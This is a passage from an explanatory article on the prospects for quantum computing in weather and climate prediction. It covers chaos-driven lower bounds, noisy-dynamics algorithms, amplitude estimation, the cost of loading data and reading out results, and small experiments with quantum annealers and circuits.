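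Their other result has no such condition, but it is much weaker. The Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation describes waves in shallow water, including *solitons*, single humps that travel without changing shape. Taller solitons travel faster. Two solitons with speeds of 1 and 1.01 look almost the same at first, but after 200 time units their peaks are 2 units apart and their overlap is about 0.68. The gap grows linearly, not exponentially, so the number of copies must grow at least as T². So nonlinearity alone does not make the known minimum number of copies grow exponentially, and an efficient algorithm for this equation may exist.

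Preparing a history state instead of the final state does not avoid the bounds, because measuring the time label of enough history states yields the final state. For the Euler equations, preparing a history state still takes an exponential number of copies of the initial state.

### From the Euler equations to the weather

Ameri and colleagues expect an exponential bound for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, but it remains unproved, and they do not know the Reynolds number above which it would hold. They also leave open whether it holds for models that replace the smallest swirls with approximations, as weather models do, and no theorem yet covers an operational weather model.

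The basic argument, however, requires only two simulations that start almost alike and end up different, not a theorem about fluids. Researchers have already run many such pairs with weather models on ordinary computers. These runs follow the full nonlinear equations until the two patterns have nothing in common, so the criticism about linearised equations does not apply to them. If those patterns were encoded in amplitudes, their overlaps at the start and end could be put into the formula with D₀ and D_T to calculate a minimum number of copies. This is numerical evidence about particular models, but it strongly suggests that a quantum computer cannot follow the daily weather for a month with only a few copies.

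The bounds are also worst-case results, so they show only that some starting states need many copies. Ameri and colleagues suggest looking for fast quantum algorithms where times are short, friction is strong or the user wants only certain properties of the flow. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who needs only the average speed of a flow may be able to solve a simpler equation without turbulence. Such averages can be insensitive to the starting state, and some newer algorithms add noise to the equations to calculate them.

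The bounds also do not rule out a smaller speedup. Lewis and colleagues expect no exponential quantum advantage for chaotic systems but do not exclude smaller ones. The result for the Euler equations concerns only the length of the simulation, so a quantum computer could still have an advantage on finer grids. Ameri and colleagues warn that even with such an advantage, long simulations would probably be impractical if the running time grows exponentially with T.

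### Does it help to know the starting data?

Weather services know the numbers their forecasts start from, but the theorems treat the initial state as unknown. In Liu and colleagues' proof, a black box supplies it. Ameri and colleagues define the task as turning k copies of the initial state into the final state, and when they discuss ways around the bound, they do not mention the case where the initial state is known.

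Strictly speaking, the theorems do not apply when the starting data are known. Liu and colleagues' pair of equations has an exact formula for its solution, so anyone who knows the two starting values can calculate the final ratio and prepare the final state directly. For a weather model, one could run the whole forecast on a classical computer and load only the result into a quantum computer, but the quantum computer would then contribute nothing to the forecast.

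Knowing the initial data helps an algorithm only if it uses the numbers directly. The Carleman algorithms use them only to prepare copies of the initial state, so they need as many copies as they would if the state were unknown. The operator can always prepare more copies, but a 30-day forecast would still take about a billion.

Someone who knows the data can also run the preparation circuit backwards, which is impossible with copies alone. This could reduce the minimum, but only to its square root. If two initial states are a small distance δ apart, replacing one state's circuit with the other's changes the computer's state by at most about δ per use, so telling them apart takes at least about 1/δ uses, compared with about 1/δ² copies. With a two-day doubling time, the minimum for a 30-day forecast falls from a billion to about 33,000, but it still grows exponentially with T.

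Another idea is to write each wind speed in binary next to the label of its grid point, instead of storing it as an amplitude. The copy-counting argument does not apply directly to this encoding. If two wind patterns differ in the last binary digit at every grid point, their binary-encoded states have an overlap of 0, so one copy is enough to tell them apart. Ameri and colleagues say that the choice of encoding makes no difference, because a quantum computer can convert one into the other. That may not follow, because any exponential growth in running time would have to come from the conversion. Nobody has yet used this encoding to simulate a general fluid in a time that depends only on log N.

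### Why a classical computer avoids the cost

A classical computer stores 3 and 3.1 as different strings of digits, so it can distinguish them with a single comparison and copy either one as often as needed. It can therefore follow two nearly identical weather patterns as they diverge.

Chaos makes the classical calculation only slightly harder, because the computer needs one more binary digit of precision each time small differences double. If they double every two days, a 30-day simulation needs 15 extra binary digits, which standard double-precision numbers easily provide.

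In amplitude encoding, precision comes from repeated sampling, as it does in an opinion poll. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, so each extra binary digit multiplies the number of copies by four. Fifteen digits take 4¹⁵ copies, or about a billion, the figure in the table for a 30-day forecast. A quantum computer can avoid this growth by running the classical program on ordinary digits, but then it needs at least as many qubits as the classical computer needs bits and loses the speedup in N.

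## Could a quantum computer forecast probabilities and averages instead?

Forecasts for weeks or months ahead give probabilities and averages, which take far fewer numbers to describe than the full state of the atmosphere. A quantum computer might calculate these without following any single weather state, and so avoid the exponential number of copies that chaos would otherwise make necessary. Researchers have proved that this is possible for some simplified fluids with added noise. A quantum computer could also estimate probabilities from fewer simulations than an ordinary ensemble needs. Neither method would extend the predictability horizon, because beyond it even the exact probabilities are the same as climatology's.

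### Why linearity does not defeat chaos

Imagine an ensemble so large that its members form a continuous cloud in the space of all possible states. The density of the cloud, ρ(x, t), gives the probability of finding the system near state x at time t. It changes according to the *Liouville equation*,

∂ρ/∂t = −Σᵢ ∂(fᵢ(x) ρ)/∂xᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is the rate of change of variable i in state x. These rates can contain products of variables, but no term multiplies ρ by itself. The equation is therefore linear, however chaotic the system is.

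In the early 1930s Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann wrote classical mechanics in the mathematical form of quantum mechanics. The later value of a measurable quantity, such as the temperature in London, also obeys a linear equation when treated as a function of the starting state. One can give every possible state an amplitude whose square is the probability density. These amplitudes evolve unitarily, like those in a quantum computer.

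Unitary evolution is compatible with chaos here because each complete weather pattern has its own place in a list of all possible patterns. The quantum states for two different, exactly known patterns therefore have an overlap of 0, however similar the patterns are, and the overlap remains 0 as the patterns move apart. In amplitude encoding, by contrast, nearby patterns are similar quantum states.

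The drawback is the length of the list. With 1,000 possible values for each variable, Lorenz's three-variable system has a billion possible states, which fit into 30 qubits. An ECMWF forecast has 8.9 billion variables, so its list would need about 89 billion qubits, compared with 34 for amplitude encoding. Used directly, this description loses the exponential saving in the number of variables, N.

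### Stripes in the cat map

If the forecaster knows the state only roughly, the distribution starts out spread over many states, and chaos then changes its shape. The *Arnold cat map*, which the mathematician Vladimir Arnold illustrated with a drawing of a cat, is a simple example. It moves each point (x, y) of a square with sides of length 1 to

new x = 2x + y, new y = x + y,

keeping only the fractional part of each result. Every step stretches small shapes by a factor of 2.618 in one direction and squeezes them by the same factor in another, so their area stays the same. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2.618, or 0.96 per step.

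Suppose the probability density starts as a single wave, high at the left and right edges of the square and low in the middle. After one step the pattern has one wave horizontally and one vertically. After two steps it has 2 and 3, after three steps 5 and 8, and after ten steps 4,181 and 6,765. The waves keep their full height, so the map has destroyed no information. But anyone who measures x and y to the nearest 1% averages over dozens of waves and finds every part of the square equally likely.

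Sensitivity to the initial condition now appears as ever finer stripes. A quantum computer could resolve them by adding only about 1.4 qubits per coordinate at each step. The difficulty is getting useful information out, because each measurement returns a single random point.

### A disputed claim

Georgeot and Shepelyansky (2001), in *Quantum Computing of Classical Chaos*, claimed that a quantum computer could simulate this map exponentially faster than a classical one, and with much less trouble from errors. They divided the square into 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ cells, so each step rearranges the cells. Their algorithm holds all the cells in superposition, using 3n − 1 qubits and 16n − 22 basic operations per step. For n = 20, it needs 59 qubits and 298 operations per step to update a distribution over about a trillion cells. A classical computer that updates every cell needs on the order of a trillion additions.

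They tested the effect of errors with a picture of a cat's face on a 128 × 128 grid. Running the map forwards for ten steps and then backwards for ten should restore the picture. In the classical test, random shifts of one cell at the moment of reversal destroyed it. In the quantum test, which they simulated on an ordinary computer, every operation had random errors of around 1%, yet the face returned almost intact and was only slightly damaged after 200 steps each way. By their formulas, errors of this size halve the accuracy of the quantum simulation after about 900 steps and of the classical simulation after about six.

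Zalka objected in *Comment on "Stable Quantum Computation of Unstable Classical Chaos"* that this comparison was unfair. Georgeot and Shepelyansky gave the quantum computer the grid version of the map, which needs only whole-number arithmetic, but expected the classical computer to follow the continuous map despite rounding errors. A classical computer can also run the grid version exactly, a point that *Quantum computation of nonlinear maps* (2021) repeats. Maassen van den Brink added in *Comments on 'Stable Quantum Computation of Unstable Classical Chaos'* that digital computers process whole numbers practically without error, so random one-cell shifts "deliberately handicapped" the classical method.

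In another *Comment on 'Stable Quantum Computation of Unstable Classical Chaos'*, Diósi (2001) explained a different weakness in the claimed speedup. Measuring the quantum computer gives one cell drawn at random from the final distribution. A classical computer can do the same by drawing one starting cell from the initial distribution and following only that cell. Both methods need one run per sample and produce the same statistics, so Diósi called the quantum advantage "illusory".

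Georgeot and Shepelyansky had also proposed using a quantum Fourier transform, which detects repeating patterns, to find large-scale features of the distribution. Diósi objected that this reveals patterns in the amplitudes, whereas the classical system has only probabilities. Maassen van den Brink pointed out that the waves of the cat map are easy to follow classically. For example, a wave with the wave numbers 1 and 1 becomes one with 2 and 3, then one with 5 and 8. The critics have the stronger argument, because a quantum state that holds a trillion probabilities is of little use if each run yields only one sample from them.

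### Adding noise

*Quantum simulation of a noisy classical nonlinear dynamics* (Bravyi, Manson-Sawko and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that calculates an average directly and keeps the exponential saving in N. It works for systems with both friction and random noise. The 2025 version required each variable to interact with only a few others, but in June 2026 Bravyi and colleagues extended it to systems in which every variable can interact with every other, as the wave patterns in a fluid do.

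The variables obey

dXᵢ = −γᵢXᵢ dt + fᵢ(X) dt + √q dWᵢ.

The first term is friction, which pulls variable i towards zero at a rate γᵢ. The second contains the nonlinear terms, which are products of two variables. The third gives the variable a random kick of typical size √(q dt) in each short time dt. The nonlinear terms must not compress the cloud of possible states, and they may move energy between variables but not create or destroy it. If the friction rates differ, this energy is weighted by those rates. Suitable versions of the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations meet these conditions.

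Let u(t, x) be the average value of some quantity at time t, over all possible kicks, for a system that started in state x. It obeys the *Kolmogorov equation*,

∂u/∂t = Σᵢ (−γᵢxᵢ + fᵢ(x)) ∂u/∂xᵢ + (q/2) Σᵢ ∂²u/∂xᵢ².

Without the last sum, this is Koopman's linear equation. The last sum comes from the noise and smooths u the way heat conduction evens out temperatures. Adding the same kind of term to the Liouville equation gives the *Fokker–Planck equation* for the probability density.

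In the cat map, noise erases the fine stripes, so a computer does not need to store them. If a random kick of about 1% of the square's width follows each step, the stripes keep 81% of their original contrast after three steps but less than a ten-thousandth of it after five.

### From variables to oscillators

Bravyi and colleagues represent each variable by a quantum harmonic oscillator, the quantum version of a mass on a spring. The oscillator's energy comes in equal portions called quanta. They write u as a sum of polynomials, in which the number of quanta in oscillator i essentially gives the power of xᵢ. One quantum in oscillator 3 stands for x₃, and one quantum each in oscillators 3 and 7 stands for x₃x₇.

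Friction makes each term of the sum decay, and terms with more quanta generally decay faster. The nonlinear part of the evolution turns one quantum into two or two into one, but it is unitary, so it cannot make the solution grow. Bravyi and colleagues proved that they can drop terms above a cutoff number of quanta, with an error that shrinks as the cutoff rises and does not depend on N. Carleman linearisation also turns products into new variables, but keeping more products can increase its error when the nonlinearity is strong.

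The remaining terms need little storage, because the computer only records which oscillators hold quanta. With 8.9 billion variables, each oscillator's label takes 34 bits, so a cutoff of 100 quanta would require 3,400 qubits.

The computer prepares a state that represents the desired quantity, such as the wind speed at one point, and evolves that state, rather than the initial weather, for a time T. It then estimates the overlap with a second state, which represents the initial condition, and multiplies the result by a known scale factor. This gives one number, the noise-averaged value of the quantity at time T. To find the wind speed at another point, the user has to repeat the whole procedure.

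### How well may the starting state be known?

The running time is linear in T and polynomial in log N, the strength of the nonlinear terms, 1/ε and one over the smallest friction rate, where ε is the acceptable error. But it grows exponentially with

Σᵢ xᵢ²/pᵢ, with pᵢ = q/(2γᵢ).

Here x is the intended starting state, and pᵢ is the variance of a random error that the method adds to the starting value of variable i.

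The added error has the same variance as the system itself has in the long run. Noise spreads each variable out while friction pulls it back, and the two eventually balance at a variance of exactly q/(2γᵢ). If the wind at some place typically differs from its average by 8 metres per second, the forecast would have to start from today's wind plus a random error of the same typical size, although weather services know the wind to within about 1 metre per second.

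Reducing the noise does not help, because it lowers pᵢ and so raises xᵢ²/pᵢ. If ten variables each start one long-run standard deviation from zero, the number of repetitions is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A hundred such variables multiply it by about 3 × 10⁴³. For a typical state of the whole system, the sum of xᵢ²/pᵢ is about N, the number of variables, so the running time grows exponentially with N. With no error in the starting state, the scale factor is infinite. Bravyi and colleagues expect that other kinds of starting noise could work, but they did not find an efficient method for a noise-free start. Their theorem also assumes that only a few variables start away from zero.

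They tested the idea on a classical computer, using a two-dimensional fluid described by 220 wave patterns. Starting from a turbulent flow, they averaged 5,000 noisy simulations. The scale factor for this flow was 73,000, which they say does not drastically increase the running time. But by their own figures, the error added to the starting state had about ten times as much energy as the turbulent flow. The number of repetitions grows with the square of the scale factor, so a quantum computer would need roughly half a trillion runs to estimate one variable's average to within 0.1. An ordinary ensemble needs 1,066 simulations for the same accuracy. With twice the noise variance, the scale factor falls to 270 and the number of quantum runs falls to several million, but the turbulent flow is then even harder to detect.

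A quantum advantage would therefore require far more than 220 variables and a starting state close to the long-run average. Bravyi and colleagues proved in 2025 that some linear systems of this kind are as hard to simulate as any quantum computation, so a classical computer is unlikely to match the algorithm in every case. For fluids, which are nonlinear, they conjecture that ordinary ensembles can match the quantum algorithm if friction grows quickly as swirls get smaller, because only a limited number of large-scale variables then matter. Viscosity in real fluids acts this way. Their test fluid had equal friction at all scales and smoothed nonlinear terms, which makes it a better candidate for a quantum advantage but a less realistic model of air.

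### Why the exponential lower bounds still hold

Ameri and colleagues proved their worst-case exponential bound for algorithms that must prepare the final state of a noise-free flow. Bravyi and colleagues' algorithm outputs a single average over a wide range of starting states. If two intended starting states differ in one variable by a hundredth of its long-run standard deviation, the random error added by the method makes the two ranges of starting values almost identical. The probability of any later event can then differ between them by at most 0.4 percentage points, however chaotic the system is. The algorithm never has to make similar states diverge, which requires exponentially many copies.

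The averages also lose their dependence on the starting state, because every term that carries information about it decays. The forecast approaches its long-run value at least as fast as e^(−γT), where γ is the smallest friction rate. That value can be calculated without a quantum computer, since the conditions on the equations guarantee a known distribution, a bell curve with variance pᵢ for each variable. The real atmosphere is a harder case, because sunlight drives it and its long-run statistics follow no such formula.

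### Estimating probabilities from fewer runs

*Amplitude estimation* is a more general method that works for any model a quantum computer can run. In an ordinary ensemble of K members, the typical sampling error in a probability P is √(P(1 − P)/K), so the number of runs needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε².

A quantum computer could put all the starting states into superposition, run the model on them in ordinary binary digits, and mark each result as "rain" or "no rain". The part marked "rain" then has a total amplitude of √P = sin θ, where P is the probability of rain. The computer then repeats a cycle in which it reverses the sign of the rain amplitudes, runs the forecast backwards, reverses another sign and runs the forecast forwards again. Each cycle turns the state by an angle of 2θ, so after m cycles the rain amplitude is sin((2m + 1)θ). Measuring after different numbers of cycles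 gives an estimate of θ, and therefore of P.

The angle builds up from cycle to cycle, so the error shrinks as 1/m. Timing a hundred swings of a pendulum improves an estimate of its period in the same way. The number of runs needed therefore grows only as 1/ε. The table shows how many times each method must run the model to estimate a probability of 20%. The figures for amplitude estimation use its standard guarantee, which holds with probability at least 81%, and those for the ordinary ensemble use the same confidence level. Each cycle counts as two runs.

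| Acceptable error | Ordinary ensemble | Amplitude estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 170 | 130 |
| 1 percentage point | 2,800 | 510 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 280,000 | 5,000 |

An ensemble of about the present size, such as ECMWF's with 101 members, would gain almost nothing from a quantum computer. The quantum runs must also follow one another in a single unbroken computation, while the members of an ordinary ensemble can run at the same time on separate processors. Because the model runs on binary digits, an ECMWF forecast with 32 bits per value would need at least 285 billion qubits.

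Bravyi and colleagues' readout needs about 1/ε² repetitions. Amplitude estimation could cut the number of runs in their example from half a trillion to around a million, which is still far more than 1,066.

### Perfect sampling beyond the horizon

Better sampling brings an ensemble closer to the exact probabilities, but those probabilities contain less and less information as the forecast goes on. In the cat map, suppose a forecaster knows only that the point lies somewhere in a box 0.01 wide. After five steps, the map has stretched the box into a strip slightly longer than the side of the square. After ten steps, the strip is about 150 times as long as the side and winds evenly through the square. The exact probability that the point is in the left half is then almost exactly 50%, as it would be for a point chosen at random. An ensemble of 100 members might give 45% or 55%, and an infinite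 one would give 50%. Measuring the starting point a hundred times more accurately would delay this loss of information by about five steps, but enlarging the ensemble would not delay it.

The effect on a weather forecast shows up in the ranked probability skill score, on which climatology scores 0. An ensemble of M members scores −1/M on average if its members are no better than random draws from climatology. With 101 members, the score is about −0.01, and perfect sampling would raise it to 0.

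Perfect sampling helps more while the ocean or another slow influence still affects the probabilities. If the exact probabilities would score 0.03, a reliable 101-member ensemble scores about 0.02. The extra 0.01 is a large relative gain, but a bigger ordinary ensemble could capture most of it. A quantum computer would mainly reduce the computation needed for that gain, if it could run the model at a comparable speed.

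### The case for climate statistics

Climate projections are a more natural use, because they don't require following a particular state of the weather for decades. Amplitude estimation would also save more simulation here, because rare events need very large samples. If a heatwave has a 1% chance of happening in any year, estimating that chance to within 0.1 percentage points, at the same 81% confidence, takes about 17,000 simulated years with an ordinary ensemble and about 1,300 with amplitude estimation.

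Another approach calculates the long-run distribution without simulating any weather. Setting the rate of change in the Fokker–Planck equation to zero leaves a linear equation for a distribution that no longer changes. Solving this equation on a grid is hard for a classical computer when there are many variables, because with ten values per variable, 20 variables have 10²⁰ combinations. A quantum computer would need only 67 qubits to encode them.

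*Quantum computing the climate?*, by Chan, Marston and colleagues, reports trying this on IBM's quantum processors, using test problems with a single variable and a known answer. They built the distribution from a limited set of mathematical functions. Using more functions should make the result more accurate, but on the quantum processors the accuracy stopped improving and then got worse. To improve the accuracy, they are testing a method that builds its circuit step by step. *Quantum Computing the Climate?*, by Marston, Chan and colleagues, describes the next stage, which uses machine learning to reduce Lorenz's 1963 system and the Held–Suarez model, a simplified global atmosphere, to equations small enough for these machines.

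These experiments show that present hardware can solve very small cases, which ordinary computers solve easily. For larger cases, the quantum method should be compared with a long classical simulation or an ensemble rather than a grid. An ensemble's sampling error depends on the number of members and how much the quantity varies, and it does not grow exponentially with the number of variables. Climate scientists rarely need the probability of every combination of variables, so the quantum method would have to beat ordinary sampling at estimating the few averages they do need.

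Schwabe, Pastori and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and challenges of quantum computing for climate modelling*, attribute most of the uncertainty in climate projections to processes smaller than the grid, such as turbulence and rising air in storms, so better sampling would not remove it. Finer grids help, but they need much more computing power, and even models with a spacing of a few kilometres approximate turbulence, shallow clouds and the formation of droplets. A quantum computer that calculated a model's statistics exactly would still reproduce any errors in how the model represents clouds.

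Schwabe and colleagues therefore look at several ways to improve the models themselves. Quantum computers might solve the equations faster, which would allow finer grids. Quantum machine learning might find better approximations for the unresolved processes, and quantum optimisation might help tune the models' many adjustable parameters, which now takes experts a lot of time. Quantum methods might also help analyse the results. Large ensembles of detailed simulations already produce more data than anyone can store, so climate scientists often calculate the statistics they want while the model is running. This approach suits quantum computers because they can output only a few numbers.

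None of these uses has yet shown a practical advantage. Schwabe and colleagues report that fast solvers for large sets of equations work only on small problems so far, because the hardware is noisy and it is difficult to load data and read out results. Quantum annealers, machines built for optimisation, already have thousands of qubits but have not clearly outperformed classical methods. Training a quantum machine-learning model can stall when changes to its settings barely affect its error. Schwabe and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models will ever have a practical advantage on real-world data.

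## What do loading the data and reading out the answer cost, and what has been tried?

Even when a fluid isn't chaotic, a quantum computer has to load the starting data as amplitudes and turn the final amplitudes back into a forecast. A billion values fit into 30 qubits, but loading them takes about a billion operations, and recovering them to within 1% takes trillions of runs. Researchers have therefore worked mostly with toy systems, or have used the quantum computer only for a small part of the calculation, one that needs little data.

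### Loading a billion numbers

A quantum computer changes its qubits through *gates*, which are basic operations on one or two qubits. Some states are easy to prepare. For example, one gate on each of 30 qubits sets all 2³⁰ (about a billion) amplitudes to the same value. Measured weather has no such simple pattern. Each gate has only a few adjustable settings, so a circuit that can produce any set of a billion values needs on the order of a billion gates. Known methods come close to this minimum. Koukoutsis, Vahala and colleagues (2025) note in *A time-marching quantum algorithm for simulation of the nonlinear Lorenz dynamics* that the operations these methods rely on take on the order of 2ⁿ gates for n qubits.

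Loading time is therefore proportional to N, as is the time for one step of an ordinary simulation. The 8.9 billion values of an ECMWF forecast would load in about 9 seconds at a billion gates per second, or two and a half hours at a million. A weather service could accept that delay if it had to load the data only once, but every run needs a fresh copy. Loading the billion copies needed for the 30-day forecast would take roughly 300 years, even at the faster rate.

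Adding about as many qubits as there are values could shorten the loading time by letting the machine apply many gates at once, but the machine would no longer be compact. Schwabe and colleagues point out that quantum solvers for large sets of equations keep their exponential speedup only if the resources needed to load the data grow as a power of the number of qubits, rather than of the number of values, and if the readout is also efficient.

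### Holevo's bound

Measuring 30 qubits gives 30 bits. A more elaborate measurement, with extra qubits attached, could give a longer string, but *Holevo's bound*, which Alexander Holevo proved in 1973, shows that the longer string would contain no more information about the original state. Suppose a sender picks message x with probability pₓ and prepares n qubits in a matching state ρₓ. The information I that a receiver can gain from any measurement satisfies

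I ≤ S(ρ) − Σ pₓ S(ρₓ) ≤ n,

where ρ is the average of the states and S is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of n qubits is never negative and never exceeds n, so the receiver learns at most n bits.

Each further run adds at most 30 bits. Giving a number to within 1% of its range takes about 6.6 bits, so a billion values contain 6.6 billion bits, and Holevo's bound requires at least 220 million runs. Simply counting outcomes takes far more. If the amplitudes are of similar size, each outcome has a probability of about 1/N. After M runs it has come up about M/N times, give or take √(M/N). An amplitude is the square root of a probability, which halves the relative error:

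relative error ≈ ½ √(N/M).

Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes 2,500 × N runs, or 2.5 trillion for a billion values. If each run took one second to load the data, the job would take about 80,000 years. The counts also leave out the signs of the amplitudes, which take further measurements to find. For a wind, the sign might distinguish east from west. Methods related to amplitude estimation could reduce the total to roughly 100 billion runs, which would still take over 3,000 years.

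Reading out a single map instead of the whole atmosphere does not help much. A map of surface temperature on ECMWF's grid contains 6.6 million of the 8.9 billion values, so only about one run in 1,350 would produce an outcome on the map. Unless the computer first amplifies that part of the state, the map takes as many runs as the whole atmosphere.

Tennie and Palmer compare readout to the game Twenty Questions. A 30-qubit computer can answer about 30 yes-or-no questions per run, such as whether it will rain in Rio tomorrow, and the programmer has to build each question into the circuit. A weather service needs millions of values, and Tennie and Palmer call the bottleneck insurmountable. Repeated runs can in principle get around it, but a full map would take too many runs to be practical.

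### Fifteen copies, fifteen steps

The same paper tests the algorithm of Lloyd, De Palma and colleagues, in which many copies of the state interact. No quantum computer could run it, so Tennie and Palmer emulated it on a classical one, for a single variable:

dx/dt = x − αx³.

Any positive starting value in this equation moves smoothly towards 1/√α, or about 0.71 for α = 2, so the equation is not chaotic. With 15 copies and time steps of 0.05, the emulated solver agreed well with ordinary methods for about 15 steps. In that time, the exact solution starting at 0.1 rises only to about 0.20. The solver's errors shrink in proportion to the number of copies but build up with every step, so it stays accurate for roughly as many steps as there are copies. Tennie and Palmer add that systems with positive Lyapunov exponents might need exponentially many copies.

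In another test, which used ten copies, the output was closer to an ensemble average than to a single classical run. The researchers say this would be remarkable if it were generally true, but they have not shown that it is.

Tennie and Palmer could not emulate Lorenz's three equations, because the method needs extra dummy variables that made the system too large. They estimated what 100 time steps would require. The quantum computer would have to solve about 10²⁰⁰ simultaneous equations. It would need roughly 655 qubits to hold the unknowns and about 100 auxiliary qubits, called *ancillas*, for precision. (Their formula, (3 × 100)¹⁰⁰, actually gives about 10²⁴⁸ equations, which would need 823 qubits.) At Lorenz's step length, 100 steps cover about one and a half loops around the attractor, which his LGP-30 computer calculated in under two minutes.

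Tennie and Palmer were more worried about the number of gates than the number of qubits. A 2017 study of a different problem, electromagnetic scattering, had estimated that solving about three billion equations would take 10²⁹ gates. Running them at a billion gates per second would take about three trillion years, and each gate could fail at most once in 10²⁹ uses. But the number of gates depends heavily on the equations, and another group had already solved a set of 131,072 equations on IBM's quantum hardware. Tennie and Palmer therefore left open how many gates Lorenz's system would need.

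The estimate for Lorenz's system assumes error-corrected qubits, each built from many noisy ones. When Tennie and Palmer wrote in 2022, IBM's machines had about 100 noisy qubits, and the company planned to reach about 1,000. Judging by the number of qubits alone, they thought it plausible that hardware could run the solver within a few years. In 2025, Schwabe and colleagues described the available machines as still noisy, with up to a few hundred qubits. In August 2026, People's Daily Online reported that fully fault-tolerant quantum computers, which can keep correcting their own errors through a long calculation, "remain years away".

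Hardware noise might do less harm in weather models than elsewhere, because forecasters already add random noise to their models. Tennie and Palmer suggest that hardware noise could play a similar role. It would have to resemble the effect of the motions that a model leaves out, and nobody has shown that it does.

They conclude that quantum computers are unlikely to replace classical ones for weather prediction in the foreseeable future, but might take over specialised tasks within a model, as graphics processors do now. A computing centre in Hefei, China, already divides its work this way between a supercomputer and three quantum computers. Its project manager, Wang Guyue, told Xinhua that the quantum machines get the subproblems with simple inputs and outputs but very complex calculations.

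### Stepping through Lorenz's equations

Experiments since then have been far smaller than a weather model, and none extends the predictability horizon. The ones that could improve forecasts within that horizon would do so by improving the initial condition or the equations, and a classical computer would still run the forecast.

Koukoutsis and colleagues designed a quantum algorithm that follows Lorenz's three-variable system step by step. It stores the state in four qubits and uses three copies of the state at one time step to produce one copy at the next. It needs only 4m − 1 copies for m steps, so 100 steps require 399 copies and about 2,200 qubits.

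The figure counts only the copies that exist at one time, so it does not contradict the proofs that chaos requires exponentially many copies. The algorithm keeps refilling its registers with fresh copies of the initial state, and the total number of operations, including the refills, grows as 3ᵐ. Twenty steps take about 3 billion operations, and 100 steps take about 4 × 10⁴⁷.

The chance of success falls even faster. After m time steps it is proportional to (1/σ²) raised to the power 3ᵐ, where σ is a number slightly above 1 that depends on the length of the time step. If σ were 1.001, the probability of completing ten steps would be about 10⁻⁵¹. Koukoutsis and colleagues would use amplitude amplification to raise the chance of success, but the number of attempts needed would still be about the square root of the original number.

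They tested the method on a classical computer and compared the results with those of a standard solver. The two attractors had very similar shapes, for both chaotic and repeating motion. But the test ran the ordinary stepping formula that the quantum circuit would carry out, so the agreement supports the formula rather than the quantum part. The chaotic example used time steps of 0.00025, so simulating one time unit on a quantum computer would take 4,000 steps and about 10¹⁹⁰⁰ operations.

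*A hybrid quantum solver for the Lorenz system* (2024) describes a different approach, in which a classical computer tunes the settings of a quantum circuit. The method was reliable in simulations, but the paper lists loading, readout and noise among its limitations.

### Finding the initial condition with an annealer

Data assimilation is a more promising task because weather services use so much computing power on it. At the Japan Meteorological Agency, it takes about 25 times as much computing power as the global forecast, according to Kotsuki, Kawasaki and Ohashi (2024), in *Quantum data assimilation*. They tried data assimilation on a *quantum annealer*, a machine that searches for the combination of many yes-or-no settings that minimizes a given quantity. *Data Assimilation on a Quantum Annealing Computer* had earlier proposed using NASA's annealer, built by D-Wave, for the same purpose.

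The test used another of Lorenz's toy systems, with 40 variables arranged in a circle:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + 8.

Kotsuki and colleagues ran the model once to represent the true weather, then took its values every six hours and added random errors to make artificial observations. The task was to adjust the initial condition so that a two-day forecast fitted the observations, while keeping the initial condition close to an earlier forecast. ECMWF and other weather services solve the same kind of problem by improving the adjustment in many small steps.

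An annealer needs binary variables, so each adjustment took four binary digits, which allow only 16 values. The 40 adjustments therefore needed 160 *logical qubits*. In D-Wave's annealer, a logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that act as one, without error correction. The machine had 5,627 physical qubits but only 177 logical ones. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

| Method | Error in initial condition | Error in 2-day forecast | Time |
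|---|---|---|---|
| Before assimilation | 0.253 | 0.527 | – |
| Classical, full equations | 0.211 | 0.252 | 13.2 s |
| Classical, linearised equations | 0.212 | 0.255 | 0.129 s |
| Annealing simulated on a graphics processor | 0.211 | 0.253 | 0.057 s |
| D-Wave annealer | 0.221 | 0.310 | 0.028 s |

The D-Wave machine was the fastest, but its two-day forecasts had the largest errors of the four methods. It reduced the forecast error by 41%, compared with 52% for the classical methods. It was nearly five times as fast as the linearised classical method, which is the fairest comparison because both used linearised equations. But that classical method ran in Python on a laptop processor, and the same problem can be solved faster. Once the equations are linear, the best adjustment is the solution to 40 simultaneous linear equations, which a laptop can solve directly in less than a millisecond.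 The annealer also needs a classical computer to run the model and calculate its input.

A full ECMWF forecast would need 36 billion logical qubits at four bits per value. A much larger and more accurate annealer could still improve forecasts within the predictability horizon by letting weather services use more observations in the time available, but it could not make the initial condition more accurate than the observations allow.

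In *A Quantum Optimization Framework for Data-Assimilation-Augmented Parameter Estimation* (2026), Ahmad, Mohammadisiahroudi and colleagues instead estimate the constants in a model's equations. More accurate constants would reduce model error, which is another way to improve forecasts within the predictability horizon. Their tests all use artificial observations and include Lorenz's three-variable system and a larger system with two layers of variables.

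A classical computer runs the model with a coarse grid of possible values for its constants, nudging each simulation towards the observations, and records how badly each one fits. It then fits a quadratic formula to these results, and a quantum optimiser searches a finer grid for the formula's minimum. For the search, Ahmad and colleagues used an IBM simulator, IBM's Kingston quantum processor and simulated quantum annealing, which imitates a quantum annealer on a classical computer. They report accurate estimates of the constants.

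Splitting the work this way avoids the readout problem, because the answer is a short string of bits that gives the constants directly. But it leaves the quantum computer to find the lowest point of a quadratic formula with a handful of unknowns, which a classical computer can calculate at once. Ahmad and colleagues kept the simulations classical because they think running nonlinear equations like these on a quantum computer is not yet practical.

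### Learning the statistics of a flow

Peter Coveney's group at University College London uses a quantum computer to learn a flow's long-run statistics. *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos with Practical Quantum Advantage* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains a circuit of 10 to 15 qubits to produce random outcomes with the same statistics as the flow. A classical neural network is then trained to predict the flow step by step, with a penalty whenever the statistics of its predictions depart from the circuit's. The method doesn't require loading a full flow pattern or doing a full readout, since a few thousand measurements give the statistics accurately enough.

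Wang and colleagues tested the network on three flows, with and without this guidance. The guidance reduced the mean squared error over the first 100 steps by 17% for a one-dimensional chaotic equation on 512 grid points, and by 7% for a two-dimensional fluid on a 64 × 64 grid. For the fluid, 100 steps are a fifth of a Lyapunov time, well inside the horizon. They continued the runs to about two Lyapunov times but judged the later part by its statistics, because they do not expect to predict the state beyond about one Lyapunov time.

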